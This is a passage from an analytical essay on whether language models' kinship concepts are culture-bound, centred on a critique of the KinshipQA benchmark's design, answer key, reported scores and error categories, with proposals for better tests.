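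An earlier study by Passmore and colleagues looked for this order by checking whether the two generations fell under the same Murdock type, but its results were inconclusive. Hallam and colleagues instead measured, in bits, how much uncertainty about one generation's terms remains once the other's are known. For each of 731 languages, they compared this figure with those for 1,000 versions in which they randomly reassigned the terms for siblings and cousins. Kinship terminologies were significantly more predictable than chance. People who learned invented kin terms in an experiment also favoured predictable systems, although a desire to mark gender sometimes interfered with this preference.

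Shuffling destroys every kind of order at once, so beating a shuffled baseline is not a demanding test, and related languages still aren't independent cases. Even so, the finding is compatible with Passmore and Jordan's. Language families differ in which relatives they group together and how those groupings change, but across families, a grouping in one generation tends to have a matching one in the next.

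*Efficient communication drives the semantic structure of kinship terminology* (Hallam, Kirby and colleagues) compares how much six features matter in 1,229 terminologies. For each language, a program searched for the feature weights that best matched similarity between relatives to similarity between the words for them. Generation was the only feature that never received a weight of zero, and it had a median weight of 0.59. Gender was next at 0.10, followed closely by whether the relative is in the speaker's direct line and the sex of the linking relative. Relative age and the speaker's sex had the lowest weights.

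The finding that generation always counts is consistent with the Crow and Omaha systems, where one word can cover relatives of different generations. A weight above zero means only that generation helps to predict the words across the whole terminology. An Omaha speaker who calls a small boy "uncle" still has different words for a father and a son.

### The shared and local parts of English kin concepts

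Much of what an English speaker knows about kinship would be useful almost anywhere. This includes the idea that a child has a birth mother and, with more exceptions, a man who fathered it. It also includes sorting relatives by generation and tracing one relative through another. Like English speakers, people in many other societies expect the terms for parents to be consistent with the terms for their children.

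Languages differ in where they draw the boundaries between kinship terms. Hindi has separate words for a mother's brother, a father's older brother and a father's younger brother, all of whom English speakers call *uncle*. Indonesian speakers distinguish older from younger siblings and ignore their sex, the reverse of the English practice. Speakers of Kayardild, in northern Australia, have a word for a sibling of the opposite sex, which a brother and sister use for each other. Navajo speakers, whose inheritance passes through women, draw especially fine distinctions among relatives linked to them through women. The English use of *cousin* for relatives on both sides of the family, and of *brother* regardless of age, is just as culture-specific.

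English kinship terms assume that a person has only one father, whereas Hawaiian-type terms give a child several. A model describing a Hawaiian-type family can mention that one of these men begot the child without imposing the English assumption, but it does impose it if it then denies that the others are fathers. This makes an answer such as "classificatory mother" harder to score, because the phrase may only distinguish the woman from the birth mother, or it may imply that she is not really a mother.

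## What would show that a model's concept is culture-bound

In the Omaha system, a man calls his mother's brother's son "uncle". *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) quotes a model that answered "cousin" when asked for this term. Such mistakes might suggest that the model's concept of a cousin is culture-bound, meaning that its boundaries follow one society's categories and the model applies it even where a question calls for another society's.

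Reaching that conclusion, and extending it from kinship to social and moral concepts in general, takes five premises:

1. Kinship systems differ in structure as well as in words.
2. A reasoner with culture-neutral concepts would do equally well in any system whose rules it knows.
3. Models do worse outside English-type structures, and their wrong answers are English categories.
4. Nothing else explains this pattern.
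5. Kinship is representative of social and moral concepts.

The premise about structure is the safest of the five, but some systems make better tests than others. Sudanese terms subdivide English categories, and Hawaiian terms combine whole ones, so a model that had only English categories could still give correct Hawaiian answers by reading the term for "father" as "father or uncle". The Iroquois, Dravidian, Crow and Omaha systems cut across English categories by classing only some uncles with the father, so a model can't produce their terms just by combining English ones.

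The premise that a neutral reasoner would do equally well on every kinship system is false as it stands, because some systems take more work than others. An English speaker gets from "mother's brother's son" to "cousin" in one step. Getting from "mother's brother's daughter" to "mother" under the Omaha rules takes a skewing step, a merging step and then the choice of the word. If a neutral reasoner got each step right 95% of the time, it would answer 95% of one-step questions correctly, but only about 86% of three-step questions (0.95³). Practice also affects accuracy. People who learned arithmetic in base ten make more mistakes in base eight, but this hardly shows that their concept of number is tied to base ten. The premise is plausible only for questions that take equal work and on which the reasoner has had equal practice.

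Sun and Kazakov found lower scores outside the English-type and Sudanese systems, but a lower score alone doesn't show that a model is applying English categories. The wrong answers are better evidence. Asked for the Omaha term for a mother's brother's son, a model might answer "son", which is the Crow term, "brother", which is the Hawaiian one, or "nephew", which is the Omaha term for a cousin on the father's side. A merely confused model should produce all of these. Only "cousin" points to English, and even that could be a careless shortening of the Iroquois "cross-cousin". A question about the mother's sister avoids this ambiguity, because every system with merging classes her as a mother, so "aunt" is a distinctly English answer.

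Ruling out other explanations is harder. Omaha rules may be difficult for models because they are long, because they are rare in training text, or because any newly defined category is hard to use. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) found that four models solved fewer puzzles about the same families when defined nonsense words replaced ordinary ones such as "parent", and that more room for reasoning could shrink the difference. The last premise, that the result extends to moral concepts, needs its own evidence, because rules usually settle disagreements about kin terms but seldom settle moral ones.

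### Four explanations of one wrong answer

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam out of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticize AI researchers for applying this distinction in only one direction, readily questioning whether a good score shows competence but rarely whether a bad score shows a lack of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats it as unsafe to infer either competence or its absence from a single test.

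There are four possible reasons a model might answer "cousin" when asked what people with Omaha kinship terms call a mother's brother's son. It may not have learned the Omaha system, or it may have learned it but use English categories unless the question names another system. It may also have learned the rule but fail to apply it, or have no concept to apply except the English one. Four kinds of question would separate these explanations. The first asks about a story set among people who use Omaha terms, without naming the system. The second names the system, and the third also states the rule that a woman's brother's son counts as her brother. The fourth uses a rule of the same form without relatives, such as one in an invented firm where a mentor's deputy's trainee holds the title of deputy.

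| Condition of the model | Omaha system implied | Omaha system named | Omaha rule supplied | Same-shaped rule, no relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the system | wrong | wrong | "uncle" | right |
| Defaults to English when no system is named | "cousin" | "uncle" | "uncle" | right |
| Knows the rule but fails to apply it | wrong | wrong | often wrong | often wrong |
| Has only the English concept | "cousin" | "cousin" | "cousin", or "uncle" as an empty label | right |

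These are predictions about how often a model gives each answer over many questions. A model may also be in different conditions for different relatives, for example if it has learned that a father's brother is classed as a father but its training data contained no examples of skewing.

The question that Sun and Kazakov print names the Omaha system but doesn't state its rules, so a model might answer "cousin" because it doesn't know them. Adding the rules to the question would test this explanation. A capable model that had lacked only the rules should then get both Martin's son and Martin's son's son right.

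Ignorance is also easy to confuse with weak command of a language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two by asking roughly 80 models both local and culture-neutral questions, in English and in the languages of 13 places. The neutral questions measure how much worse a model does just because a question isn't in English. With this loss subtracted, models nearly always had better access to local knowledge in the local language, even where their raw scores in that language were worse. The same subtraction would work for kinship. If a model scored 30 points lower on Omaha questions than on English-type ones, and 20 points lower on hard rules about an invented firm than on easy ones, culture could explain only the remaining 10 points.

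Defaulting to the English kinship system when no system is named would suggest that a model's concept is culture-bound. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) describe a similar default in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The researchers also tested seven models on matters such as likely names and cities, comparing questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with English versions that began by saying where the user lived. The models usually scored more than 10 points higher on the English versions, and in one case 68 points higher.

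That comparison changes the language as well as the context, so some of the gap could come from the models' weaker Bengali or Turkish. But putting one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap, which suggests that the models mainly lacked a cue. This default matters because users seldom state their culture. It can't explain the "cousin" answer, however, because that question named the Omaha system.

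**A model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.** People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so examiners accept the definition as evidence of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for seven models from 2024 and 2025, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they misjudged over a quarter of the examples (guessing would get half wrong) and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit one. For example, GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then acknowledged that the words did not rhyme.

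Those models are old, and the percentages probably don't describe current ones. But the study shows that a model can state a rule and then break it even when no foreign culture is involved. Sun and Kazakov report the same gap between stating and following kinship rules, but that gap alone isn't evidence that a model's concept is culture-bound.

A model can fail to apply a concept for ordinary reasons. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model may fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. The form of the answer also matters. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) found that one model chose the right Hindi, Tamil or Korean kin term from four options in 90.67% of cases but used it when writing a message itself in only 36.00%. They don't take the higher figure as proof that the model knows the words, since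 the options themselves help. But a researcher who saw only the first score would judge the model very differently from one who saw only the second.

A model that has **only the English concept** should handle the invented firm but still fail with Martin's son, even when given the rule and plenty of room to reason. It might obey the instruction to say "uncle" without changing anything else, which follow-up questions would reveal. Under the Omaha rules, the daughter of any man Anton calls "uncle" is his "mother", and the man's son is another "uncle". In English, an uncle's children are cousins. A model that calls Martin's son "uncle" but calls the boy's future children "cousins", or assumes the boy must be older than Anton, has attached a new word to the English concept.

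A model could also have both concepts, with the English one interfering. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who struggles on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. They also describe small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, that had already formed a general method but still made errors because of answers memorised earlier, until further training removed them. A model with this problem would answer "cousin" on some attempts and "uncle" on others, and supplying the rule should make "uncle" more likely even when "cousin" remains the more probable answer. Researchers can check this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two words.

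An English concept that intrudes in this way is culture-bound by the definition above, because the model applies it where it doesn't belong. But intrusion is a matter of degree, and it is a much weaker finding than that the model has no other concept. A single run of correct answers about Martin's son, his sister and their children would refute the stronger claim.

### Calculating a system and living by it

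Correct answers are also inconclusive. An anthropology student can use Lounsbury's rules to write "father" for a father's sister's son in a Crow exercise while still thinking of him as a cousin. A short computer program could do the exercise too. A model that passes may therefore be applying a conversion procedure to English concepts, or may have memorised the table from a textbook.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam designed for people works only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, which the examiner can anticipate. We don't know whether models misunderstand things in the same ways, so a few correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. To rule out memorisation, examiners could ask about relatives whom textbooks don't list, or about variants that depart from the textbook table, such as the Trobriand one.

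Such exercises would not test what a kin term means for conduct, no matter how many were run. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces this usage to Bernard Williams. Kin terms often seem to be thick. When Anton calls Martin's daughter "mother", he classifies her and marks her as someone he may not marry. A model that worked out "mother" and then suggested her as a bride would have grasped only the descriptive part of the term.

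A useful test of whether a model's kinship concepts are culture-bound can't require a life within a family, since models don't live by English kinship either. Someone could object that without such a life, a marriage rule is just one more fact for the student to learn. But the same limitation applies to English kinship terms. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) discusses an AI-generated podcast in which a host mentions the old films "your grandma might watch". From a human presenter, the remark would draw on family memories and build rapport. It doesn't here, because the model has no grandmother. A model would fail a test of having relatives equally in English and in Omaha, so the result wouldn't show a bias towards either. A fairer test is whether a model draws practical conclusions from an Omaha "mother" as readily as from an English one.

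Calculating kin terms also doesn't mark someone as an outsider, since Pitjantjatjara speakers can themselves use a calculation to extend the word for mother. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a competence merely because a model achieves it differently from a person. They contrast a lookup table of memorised sums with a general method of addition, which counts as competence even if no human adds that way. By this standard, a model that handles new relatives, new variants and the consequences for marriage has an Omaha concept of an uncle in a reasonable sense, whatever steps it uses.

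### Relatives as paths on a family tree

Questions for models usually describe a relative by a genealogical path, such as "mother's brother's son". Sun and Kazakov defend this because any biological kin relation can in principle be described in terms of biological fathers and mothers. Schneider criticized anthropologists for taking it for granted that kinship has a genealogical basis, and his criticism would apply to such a test too.

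The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu raised a different objection in a passage quoted in Hodges' Model's blog post *Bourdieu* (2025), where he compared a family tree to a map of every possible route. The ties that people keep up are more like "beaten tracks", and the rest resemble "abandoned roads on an old map". On this view, two boys may have the same path to Anton while only one of them is an uncle to him in practice, so a question that gives only the path omits the information needed to tell them apart.

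The wording may also favour English. "Mother's brother's son" is how an English speaker would explain one kind of cousin, so the phrase may prompt the answer "cousin". Sun and Kazakov list the step from "mother's sister" to "aunt" among universal genealogical facts, which other systems may then override. The sibling relationship is biological, but calling the woman an aunt rather than a mother is the English classification. Treating that classification as the biological starting point builds the English default into the description of the test.

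Paths still have some use, because people in many societies do trace one relative through another. But a benchmark maker could check how much the wording matters by following Read, who derived the Omaha pattern from kin terms alone. The prompt would state that the son of any man one calls "maternal uncle" is also a "maternal uncle", and then ask what Anton calls the son of a particular "maternal uncle". If a model answers this correctly but fails when given the path MBS (mother's brother's son), the notation is at least part of the problem. If it answers "cousin" both times, the objection is much weaker.

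### Culture as a list of facts

Two papers from 2025 criticise tests of models' cultural knowledge more generally. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 such benchmarks and found that most treat culture as a set of facts to recall or attitudes to survey. Anthropologists, by contrast, see it as something people do, argue over and change. The paper identifies six recurring faults:

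- drawing material from websites whose users are mostly Western and urban
- treating countries as cultures
- letting a few annotators speak for a whole group
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales
- assuming that members of a culture agree
- removing the context of a situation

Kinship tests avoid some of these faults because the Omaha system isn't defined by national borders and its terms aren't survey answers. But they are more likely to go wrong when speakers disagree or when usage depends on context. A question with one right answer can't account for speakers who switch between skewed and unskewed terms, as the Fanti do.

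Zhou and colleagues ask where a model's cultural facts come from. They distinguish the practice of calling a soft drink "pop" in the American Midwest from the common remark that Midwesterners say "pop". The remark is a stereotype, even if it is true. Researchers who collect facts from discussions of a culture collect such remarks, so they learn how the writers see the group and miss whatever nobody thinks worth mentioning. Anthropologists and their students probably wrote much of the training text about Omaha kinship terms, so a model's correct answers may be better evidence of what it has learned about anthropology than of what it has learned about any Omaha community.

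Sun and Kazakov acknowledge AlKhamissi and colleagues' criticism, but reply that kinship suits tests of reasoning because it works as a computational system with formal rules. Their reply justifies testing whether a model can follow a stated rule that conflicts with English categories, even if no living community follows that rule exactly. It doesn't support broader claims about cultural competence, which would need evidence of how people use the terms.

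Benchmark makers who want to support the broader claims can borrow methods from existing work. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing how people use a concept such as kinship in legal, religious and everyday settings, and recording disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. For *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,719 items about social life in Bangladesh, and prompted the models only in Bangla. They dropped about 13% of the draft items as too ambiguous or too weakly grounded in the culture. Because pronoun usage varies, they accepted two answers to a pronoun item if both were appropriate. But their 345 kinship items describe relatives as chains of descent and marriage, each with a single correct term, and they treated any disagreement about these items as an annotator's error.

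Kinship items could also allow for variation. Gurindji speakers, for example, use skewed terms in some situations and not in others. An item written with them could present the same woman in two conversations, one about a possible marriage and one about who gave birth to whom, and accept a different term for her in each.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest a less ambitious goal, localisation, which means adapting a particular product to a particular group of users. For example, the developer of an app that writes wedding invitations in Hindi must make sure the app uses the right title for a father's elder brother. They can test this with the families who will send the invitations, without first deciding whether the model understands Indian kinship.

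## KinshipQA, a test of models on seven kinship systems

The "cousin" answer to the Omaha question comes from KinshipQA, a benchmark that Sun and Kazakov of the University of York released in January 2026. Its 3,134 questions about invented families cover the seven kinship systems in the table of Anton's relatives. It seems to be the only published experiment that asks models to reason within the Hawaiian, Iroquois, Dravidian, Crow and Omaha systems, so much of the evidence on how models handle these systems depends on how well the benchmark was built.

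KinshipQA's forerunner is CLUTRR, a 2019 benchmark of short family stories. *Introducing CLUTRR* describes it as a test of whether a program can work out the rules of kinship and apply them in new combinations, but all the benchmark's answers are English kin terms.

Sun and Kazakov mainly wanted to measure multi-hop reasoning, the ability to combine several stated facts to infer an unstated one. They chose kinship partly because societies differ in which relatives they have words for. They expected both people and models to do best on distinctions that matter in the culture they learned from. For example, Orthodox Christians have more reason than Protestants to tell second cousins from third cousins, because their Church forbids marriage between second cousins but permits it between third cousins. Sun and Kazakov reasoned that if scores varied with the kinship system, models might also behave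 inconsistently across cultures in other areas.

### How the test works

A program first simulates a population that grows from four people to between 60 and 70 over 50 simulated years. People marry by the rules of the chosen system. The English-type rules forbid only marriage between siblings. The Iroquois rules allow cross-cousins but not parallel cousins to marry, the Dravidian rules favour cross-cousin marriage, and the Crow and Omaha rules forbid certain marriages between clans or within them. Sun and Kazakov generated one population for each system.

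The program stores each family in an ontology, a database that holds facts together with rules for classifying them. One part records biological links, such as who someone's father is, and another records categories, such as classificatory parent or cross-cousin. The program queries this database to find the right answers and uses templates to turn the facts into sentences like "Alice is the mother of Bob". A model is given only the facts it needs to answer the question.

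The questions fall into four categories:

- **Fact retrieval** (350 questions) asks for something the text states outright, such as who John's father is.
- **Multi-hop biological** questions (1,050) require two to four links, such as finding a paternal uncle.
- **Order and counting** questions (700) ask how many siblings someone has, or who is older.
- **Cultural** questions (1,034) ask the model to classify relatives by a named system, for example to list someone's parents according to Hawaiian kinship.

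About 660 of the cultural questions are override questions, whose right answer under the named system differs from the ordinary English one.

Sun and Kazakov tested three closed models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three whose weights anyone can download (Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-R1-32B). The prompt contained the family facts and the question, with no worked examples, and told the model to give only the answer. None of the questions shown in the paper includes the rules of the kinship system it names, so the model has to recall them. The main score is exact match, so for the 43.8% of questions with more than one valid answer, a list with a missing or extra name counts as wrong.

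### What the models scored

The first two columns of figures cover all four categories. The last covers only cultural questions about the five systems that merge relatives.

| Model | English-type and Sudanese (%) | Other five systems (%) | Cultural questions, other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.8 | 81.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.1 | 75.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.2 | 84.3 | 61.4 |
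| Qwen3-32B | 96.7 | 83.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9 | 84.5 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 94.3 | 77.3 | 51.0 |

Sun and Kazakov give averages of 96.0%, 81.8% and 58.9% for the three columns, but these cover only the three open models. The averages for all six models are 94.3%, 81.0% and 58.0%, which makes the gap between the two groups of systems 13.3 points instead of 14.1. The gap is at least 11 points for every model.

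Nearly all of this gap comes from the cultural questions. The open models averaged about 97% on both fact retrieval and multi-hop biological questions across all seven systems. If cultural questions make up a third of each system's questions, as they do of the whole benchmark, the drop on them accounts for about 12 of the 13 points. So the models had little trouble following a family that marries by Omaha rules, but they had trouble naming its members by those rules.

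The results for each kinship system show the pattern more clearly. The last two columns split the cultural questions by whether the system's answer differs from or matches the English one.

| System | All questions (%) | Cultural (%) | Override (%) | No override (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-type | 94.3 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Sudanese | 94.2 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Dravidian | 84.0 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 88.0 |
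| Hawaiian | 82.8 | 63.9 | 72.4 | 90.2 |
| Iroquois | 80.2 | 57.6 | 68.5 | 88.7 |
| Crow | 80.6 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 91.4 |
| Omaha | 77.4 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 91.7 |

Averaged over the five systems, models got 66.4% of the override questions right and 90.0% of the others. This gap is the best evidence in the paper that English categories matter. Both sets of questions concern the same systems, so the mere mention of an unfamiliar system can't explain the gap. The gap is also largest for Omaha and Crow, the two systems with skewing.

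The same figures are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. A model that always answered in English categories would get every override question wrong. These models got most of them right, so for many relatives they evidently used something other than the English category. It is less clear whether they could handle skewing. Omaha and Crow speakers, like Iroquois speakers, also class a father's brother as a father, and questions about him count as overrides too. A model that applied merging correctly but not skewing might still get half of the Omaha override questions right, and Sun and Kazakov's tables don't report merging and skewing questions separately.

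The reported scores are also inconsistent. The score for all cultural questions in a system should lie between the scores for its two parts, but in all five systems it is lower than both. For Omaha, it is 44.1%, while the parts are 51.9% and 91.7%. Averaging over different models is unlikely to explain this, because even the best of the six scored only 64.5% on all cultural questions. The figures may come from different runs or scoring methods. If the overall cultural scores are correct, and models did answer 90% of the non-override questions correctly, their accuracy on override questions was probably nearer 55% than 66.4%. The drop would then be larger than Sun and Kazakov report.

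Other discrepancies are smaller. The text gives 57.8% for Crow cultural questions, where the table has 55.2%, and puts the Omaha drop at 39.3 points instead of 39.8. It also wrongly describes Omaha's 44.1% as barely above chance for questions with two possible answers. Chance on such questions would be 50%, and these questions are not of that kind. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the results, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of two or three points.

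### Problems with the answer key

Sun and Kazakov describe their computed answers as 100% accurate. Querying a database ensures that every answer follows from its rules, but not that those rules match the kinship system in question. The paper's list of answers for eight kinds of relative suggests that some of the rules don't.

The Sudanese system is the clearest case. Sun and Kazakov describe all its terms as unique, yet their list has a single column for English-type and Sudanese answers. The column separates paternal from maternal uncles and aunts but gives "cousin" for the children of all four. A model with no knowledge of the Sudanese system would therefore lose no points by using English kinship terms. As expected, the scores for the two systems are almost identical.

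The main comparison is therefore between English kinship, counted twice, and five other systems. This loses a useful control, because Sudanese terms are foreign to English speakers but only subdivide English categories. If models did well on real Sudanese questions and badly on Iroquois ones, they would seem to struggle with categories that cut across English ones. If they did badly on both, they might struggle with any classification other than the English one.

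The Iroquois and Dravidian systems also share a column, which gives "parallel cousin" as the answer for a father's brother's child. But Iroquois speakers call this child "brother" or "sister", and Sun and Kazakov themselves describe parallel cousins as siblings in the Iroquois system. A model that answered "brother" would be closer to Iroquois usage than the answer key is, but exact-match scoring could well mark it wrong.

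Models scored 71.6% on Dravidian cultural questions and 57.6% on Iroquois ones, which is odd because the two systems have the same answers for all eight relatives. Sun and Kazakov suggest that models have seen more text about Dravidian kinship because it is associated with widely spoken South Asian languages. The Dravidian questions may also have come out easier by chance, since each system has only one simulated population. The program can generate new populations on demand, and testing models on ten for each system would show how much scores vary by chance.

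The list leaves out Crow and Omaha. In a separate description of the Omaha system, Sun and Kazakov write that a mother's brother's children are "mothers/male mothers", but their answer to the printed Omaha question is "mother's brother" or "uncle". "Male mother" is presumably a literal term for a mother's brother, but a model that used it might not get credit.

Computed answers can be wrong in English as well. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) mentions nine short CLUTRR stories in which the benchmark's own rules give two different relations. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) identifies CLUTRR questions that would have no definite answer in real families, partly because two children of the same parent may be only half-siblings. Such errors lower all scores a little. The errors in KinshipQA are more worrying because they seem to be concentrated in the non-English systems, where they would widen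 the gap that the benchmark measures.

### Longer chains and longer lists

Sun and Kazakov break down the models' scores by the number of links, or hops, in a question. They conclude from this that the length of the chain and the kinship system both limit the models, and that each makes the other's effect worse.

| Links in the question | English-type and Sudanese (%) | Other five systems (%) | Gap (points) |
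|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0 | 87.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 83.6 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 97.6 | 68.5 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 0.6 |

The gap is widest at three links and almost disappears at four. As Sun and Kazakov point out, four-link questions are mostly biological, while three-link questions more often involve cultural classification. This undermines their conclusion, because the same pattern could appear even if chain length had no effect. Suppose that models get 95% of ordinary questions and 55% of override questions right, however long the chain. If a quarter of the two-link questions and two-thirds of the three-link questions are overrides, the scores will be 85% and 68%, close to the 83.6% and 68.5% in the table. Separating the effect of overrides from that of chain length would require comparing override questions with other cultural questions of the same length.

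The table also does not support the statement that accuracy falls from one link to three in every system. In the English-type and Sudanese column, accuracy rises from 93.0% to 97.6%. This is probably because only 350 of the 985 one-link questions are simple fact retrieval. By the paper's definitions, the other 635 must be order and counting questions, which models found harder than following a chain.

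The length of the answer is another possible cause of the gap, and the paper doesn't control for it. Merging makes categories bigger. If someone asks for Anton's parents, the English answer has two names, Felix and Maria. The Hawaiian answer has six, because Frank, Martin, Flora and Marta are parents too. A model that got each name right 95% of the time would produce a perfect list of two in 90% of cases and a perfect list of six in 74%. These figures are close to the 90.2% and 72.4% that models scored on the two kinds of Hawaiian question. Exact-match scoring could therefore produce a gap of this size by itself, though this doesn't prove that list length explains the Hawaiian result, since many questions ask for something other than a list of parents. Scores that gave credit for each correct name, reported separately for each system, would show whether models leave out classificatory parents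 more often than other relatives.

### What kinds of mistake the models made

Reading the wrong answers is a better way to look for English categories. Sun and Kazakov checked 200 incorrect responses from GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 by hand. For this part, they used a different prompt, which took the models through five written steps. Their table of results contains 382 errors. Some of the 200 responses may have contained more than one error, or the two numbers may refer to different samples.

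| Type of error | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete chain | 114 | 29.8 |
| Counting error | 92 | 24.1 |
| Cultural default | 81 | 21.2 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 12.6 |
| Over-inclusion | 35 | 9.2 |
| Other | 12 | 3.1 |

More than half of the errors (53.9%) were failures to follow a chain of relationships or to count. In one example from the English-type system, the model was asked for the grandchildren of Lisa's paternal uncle, Larry. It was given the names of Larry's three children and six grandchildren, but it listed the children. Knowledge of other cultures would not have prevented this error.

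Sun and Kazakov use "cultural default" for answers that apply English-type terms to another system, such as calling a classificatory mother an aunt. These errors are a minority, at 21.2%, but they are the paper's most direct evidence on whether the models' concepts are culture-bound. Sun and Kazakov emphasize that the errors occurred only outside the English-type and Sudanese systems, and infer that models probably default to Western kinship structures.

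Cultural default errors can't appear in the English-type system, because the English term is the right answer there. They can't appear in the Sudanese system either if its key uses the English labels, so their absence from both systems wouldn't show what the models' defaults are. Counting wrong answers that come from another non-English system, such as the Crow "son" in reply to an Omaha question, would be more informative, but the table has no category for them.

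The printed Omaha example, in which the model answered "cousin" instead of "uncle", fits Sun and Kazakov's interpretation. The length of the chain can't explain the error, because the question gives the whole path from John to his mother's brother's son and there is no family tree to search. This is a problem for Sun and Kazakov's more general explanation, that models struggle because they have to apply cultural rules and track a chain at the same time.

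But besides leaving out the Omaha rules, the example asks a question that a model could answer from memory, without reasoning. Sun and Kazakov call the benchmark contamination-proof because it uses newly invented families, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. The answer to this question, however, doesn't depend on the family, and any textbook account of Omaha kinship gives it.

The names in the questions may also affect the models' answers. The Omaha question uses John and a Crow question uses Samantha Williams, which both sound English. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word could make a model answer for the right culture, so an English name might make it answer for an English-speaking one. Repeating the questions with other names, or with letters, would be an easy way to check.

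The Crow example is less convincing. The task is to name all of Samantha Williams's classificatory mothers under the Crow system. Her mother is Lisa, and Lisa's sister is Michelle. The model listed both women. The answer key lists only Michelle, on the grounds that the birth mother is not a *classificatory* mother. Sun and Kazakov present the model's answer as a cultural default error.

Many anthropologists use "classificatory mother" only for women other than the birth mother, so the answer key is defensible. But the distinction comes from anthropologists' English terminology. In the Crow system, as in the Iroquois type of merging, one term covers both women. NACLO's *Family Ties* (2021), a linguistics contest puzzle, explains this for the Yanomamö, who have Iroquois-type terms. A model relying on English categories would have left Michelle out or called her an aunt. This model misunderstood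 a technical term, but it put her in the same class as Lisa, as a Crow speaker would.

Sun and Kazakov elsewhere call listing too many people "over-inclusion". They count it as a cultural error, which brings the cultural total to 30.4%. Without it, the total is 21.2%. They say that models which over-include fail to see that cultural terms redefine categories and don't merely expand them. In this example, though, the Crow term for mother does expand the English category, since it covers both the birth mother and her sister.

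Some errors could also fit more than one category. A model asked to list Anton's fathers in the Hawaiian system might name Felix and Frank but omit Martin. It may have miscounted, used the Iroquois rule, or avoided calling a mother's brother a father. A reader has to decide which, and the model's written reasoning is only a partial guide, so the true share of English defaults might be higher or lower than 21.2%.

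Sun and Kazakov conclude from the gap between citing cultural rules and applying them that more training data won't be enough and that models may need a different architecture. This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which didn't vary the training data or the architecture. Elsewhere in the paper, they use training data to explain why Dravidian questions were easier than Iroquois ones. The prompt may also be partly responsible for the gap. Its fourth step tells the model to apply cultural rules if the context mentions any, but the context in the printed examples doesn't, so a model that followed the instruction literally could have skipped the step.

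### No human scores and no newer models

Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that they have no scores from people, which makes it hard to say how bad 44.1% is. Most English speakers would presumably say "cousin" if asked the Omaha question with no explanation. Anthropology students who had just learned the rules would do better, but might still make mistakes on a list of six relatives. If English-speaking people showed the same drop on override questions as the models, the models' concepts could still be culture-bound, but no more so than those of the people whose writing they learned from. The most useful comparison would probably be between people and models given the same written page of rules.

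Asking for only the answer may also have lowered some models' scores, since many of the questions take several steps. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and probably worked through the steps anyway, but the others may not have. In Pashby's later test on English-type family puzzles in ordinary words, a newer Qwen model got 72.2% right with its reasoning mode off and 83.6% with a modest allowance for reasoning, although two Gemma models already had close to perfect scores without it. Reasoning might help more on Crow and Omaha questions, which involve more steps than most of these puzzles, but it would not help a model that doesn't know the rules.

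The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and the closed ones were mid-tier versions chosen to save money. Sun and Kazakov argue that their findings probably generalise because models from different families showed the same pattern. But agreement among six small or mid-sized models from the same period is weak evidence about larger and later ones.

Newer models would almost certainly make fewer of the most common errors. *Attention at Absolute Zero*, from November 2026, reports that frontier reasoning models score higher on CLUTRR's stories, which have chains of up to ten relations, than a system designed for such chains. KinshipQA's chains have at most four. If failures to follow a chain mostly disappeared, any remaining English defaults would be much easier to see.

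Nobody appears to have published KinshipQA results for any model beyond the original six. Researchers still test recent models on CLUTRR, as *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) does with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The closest later experiments measure other things. Pashby's puzzles all have English answers, and Pardasani and Singh asked newer models to use real Hindi, Tamil and Korean kin terms in messages. It is therefore unknown whether a current model would still call an Omaha speaker's mother's brother's son a cousin, though this would be easy to test.

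## Whether the difficulty is cultural or belongs to any unfamiliar rule

KinshipQA's gap of about 24 points on override questions may arise because the models' concepts of relatives are English. But models may do worse with any rule that departs from familiar usage, whether it comes from Omaha kinship, a board game or an experiment. In that case the gap would be evidence about how models handle definitions and would have little to do with culture.

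The closest test of this second explanation is the experiment that Pashby published in September 2026, which involves no foreign kinship system at all.

### The same families in nonsense words

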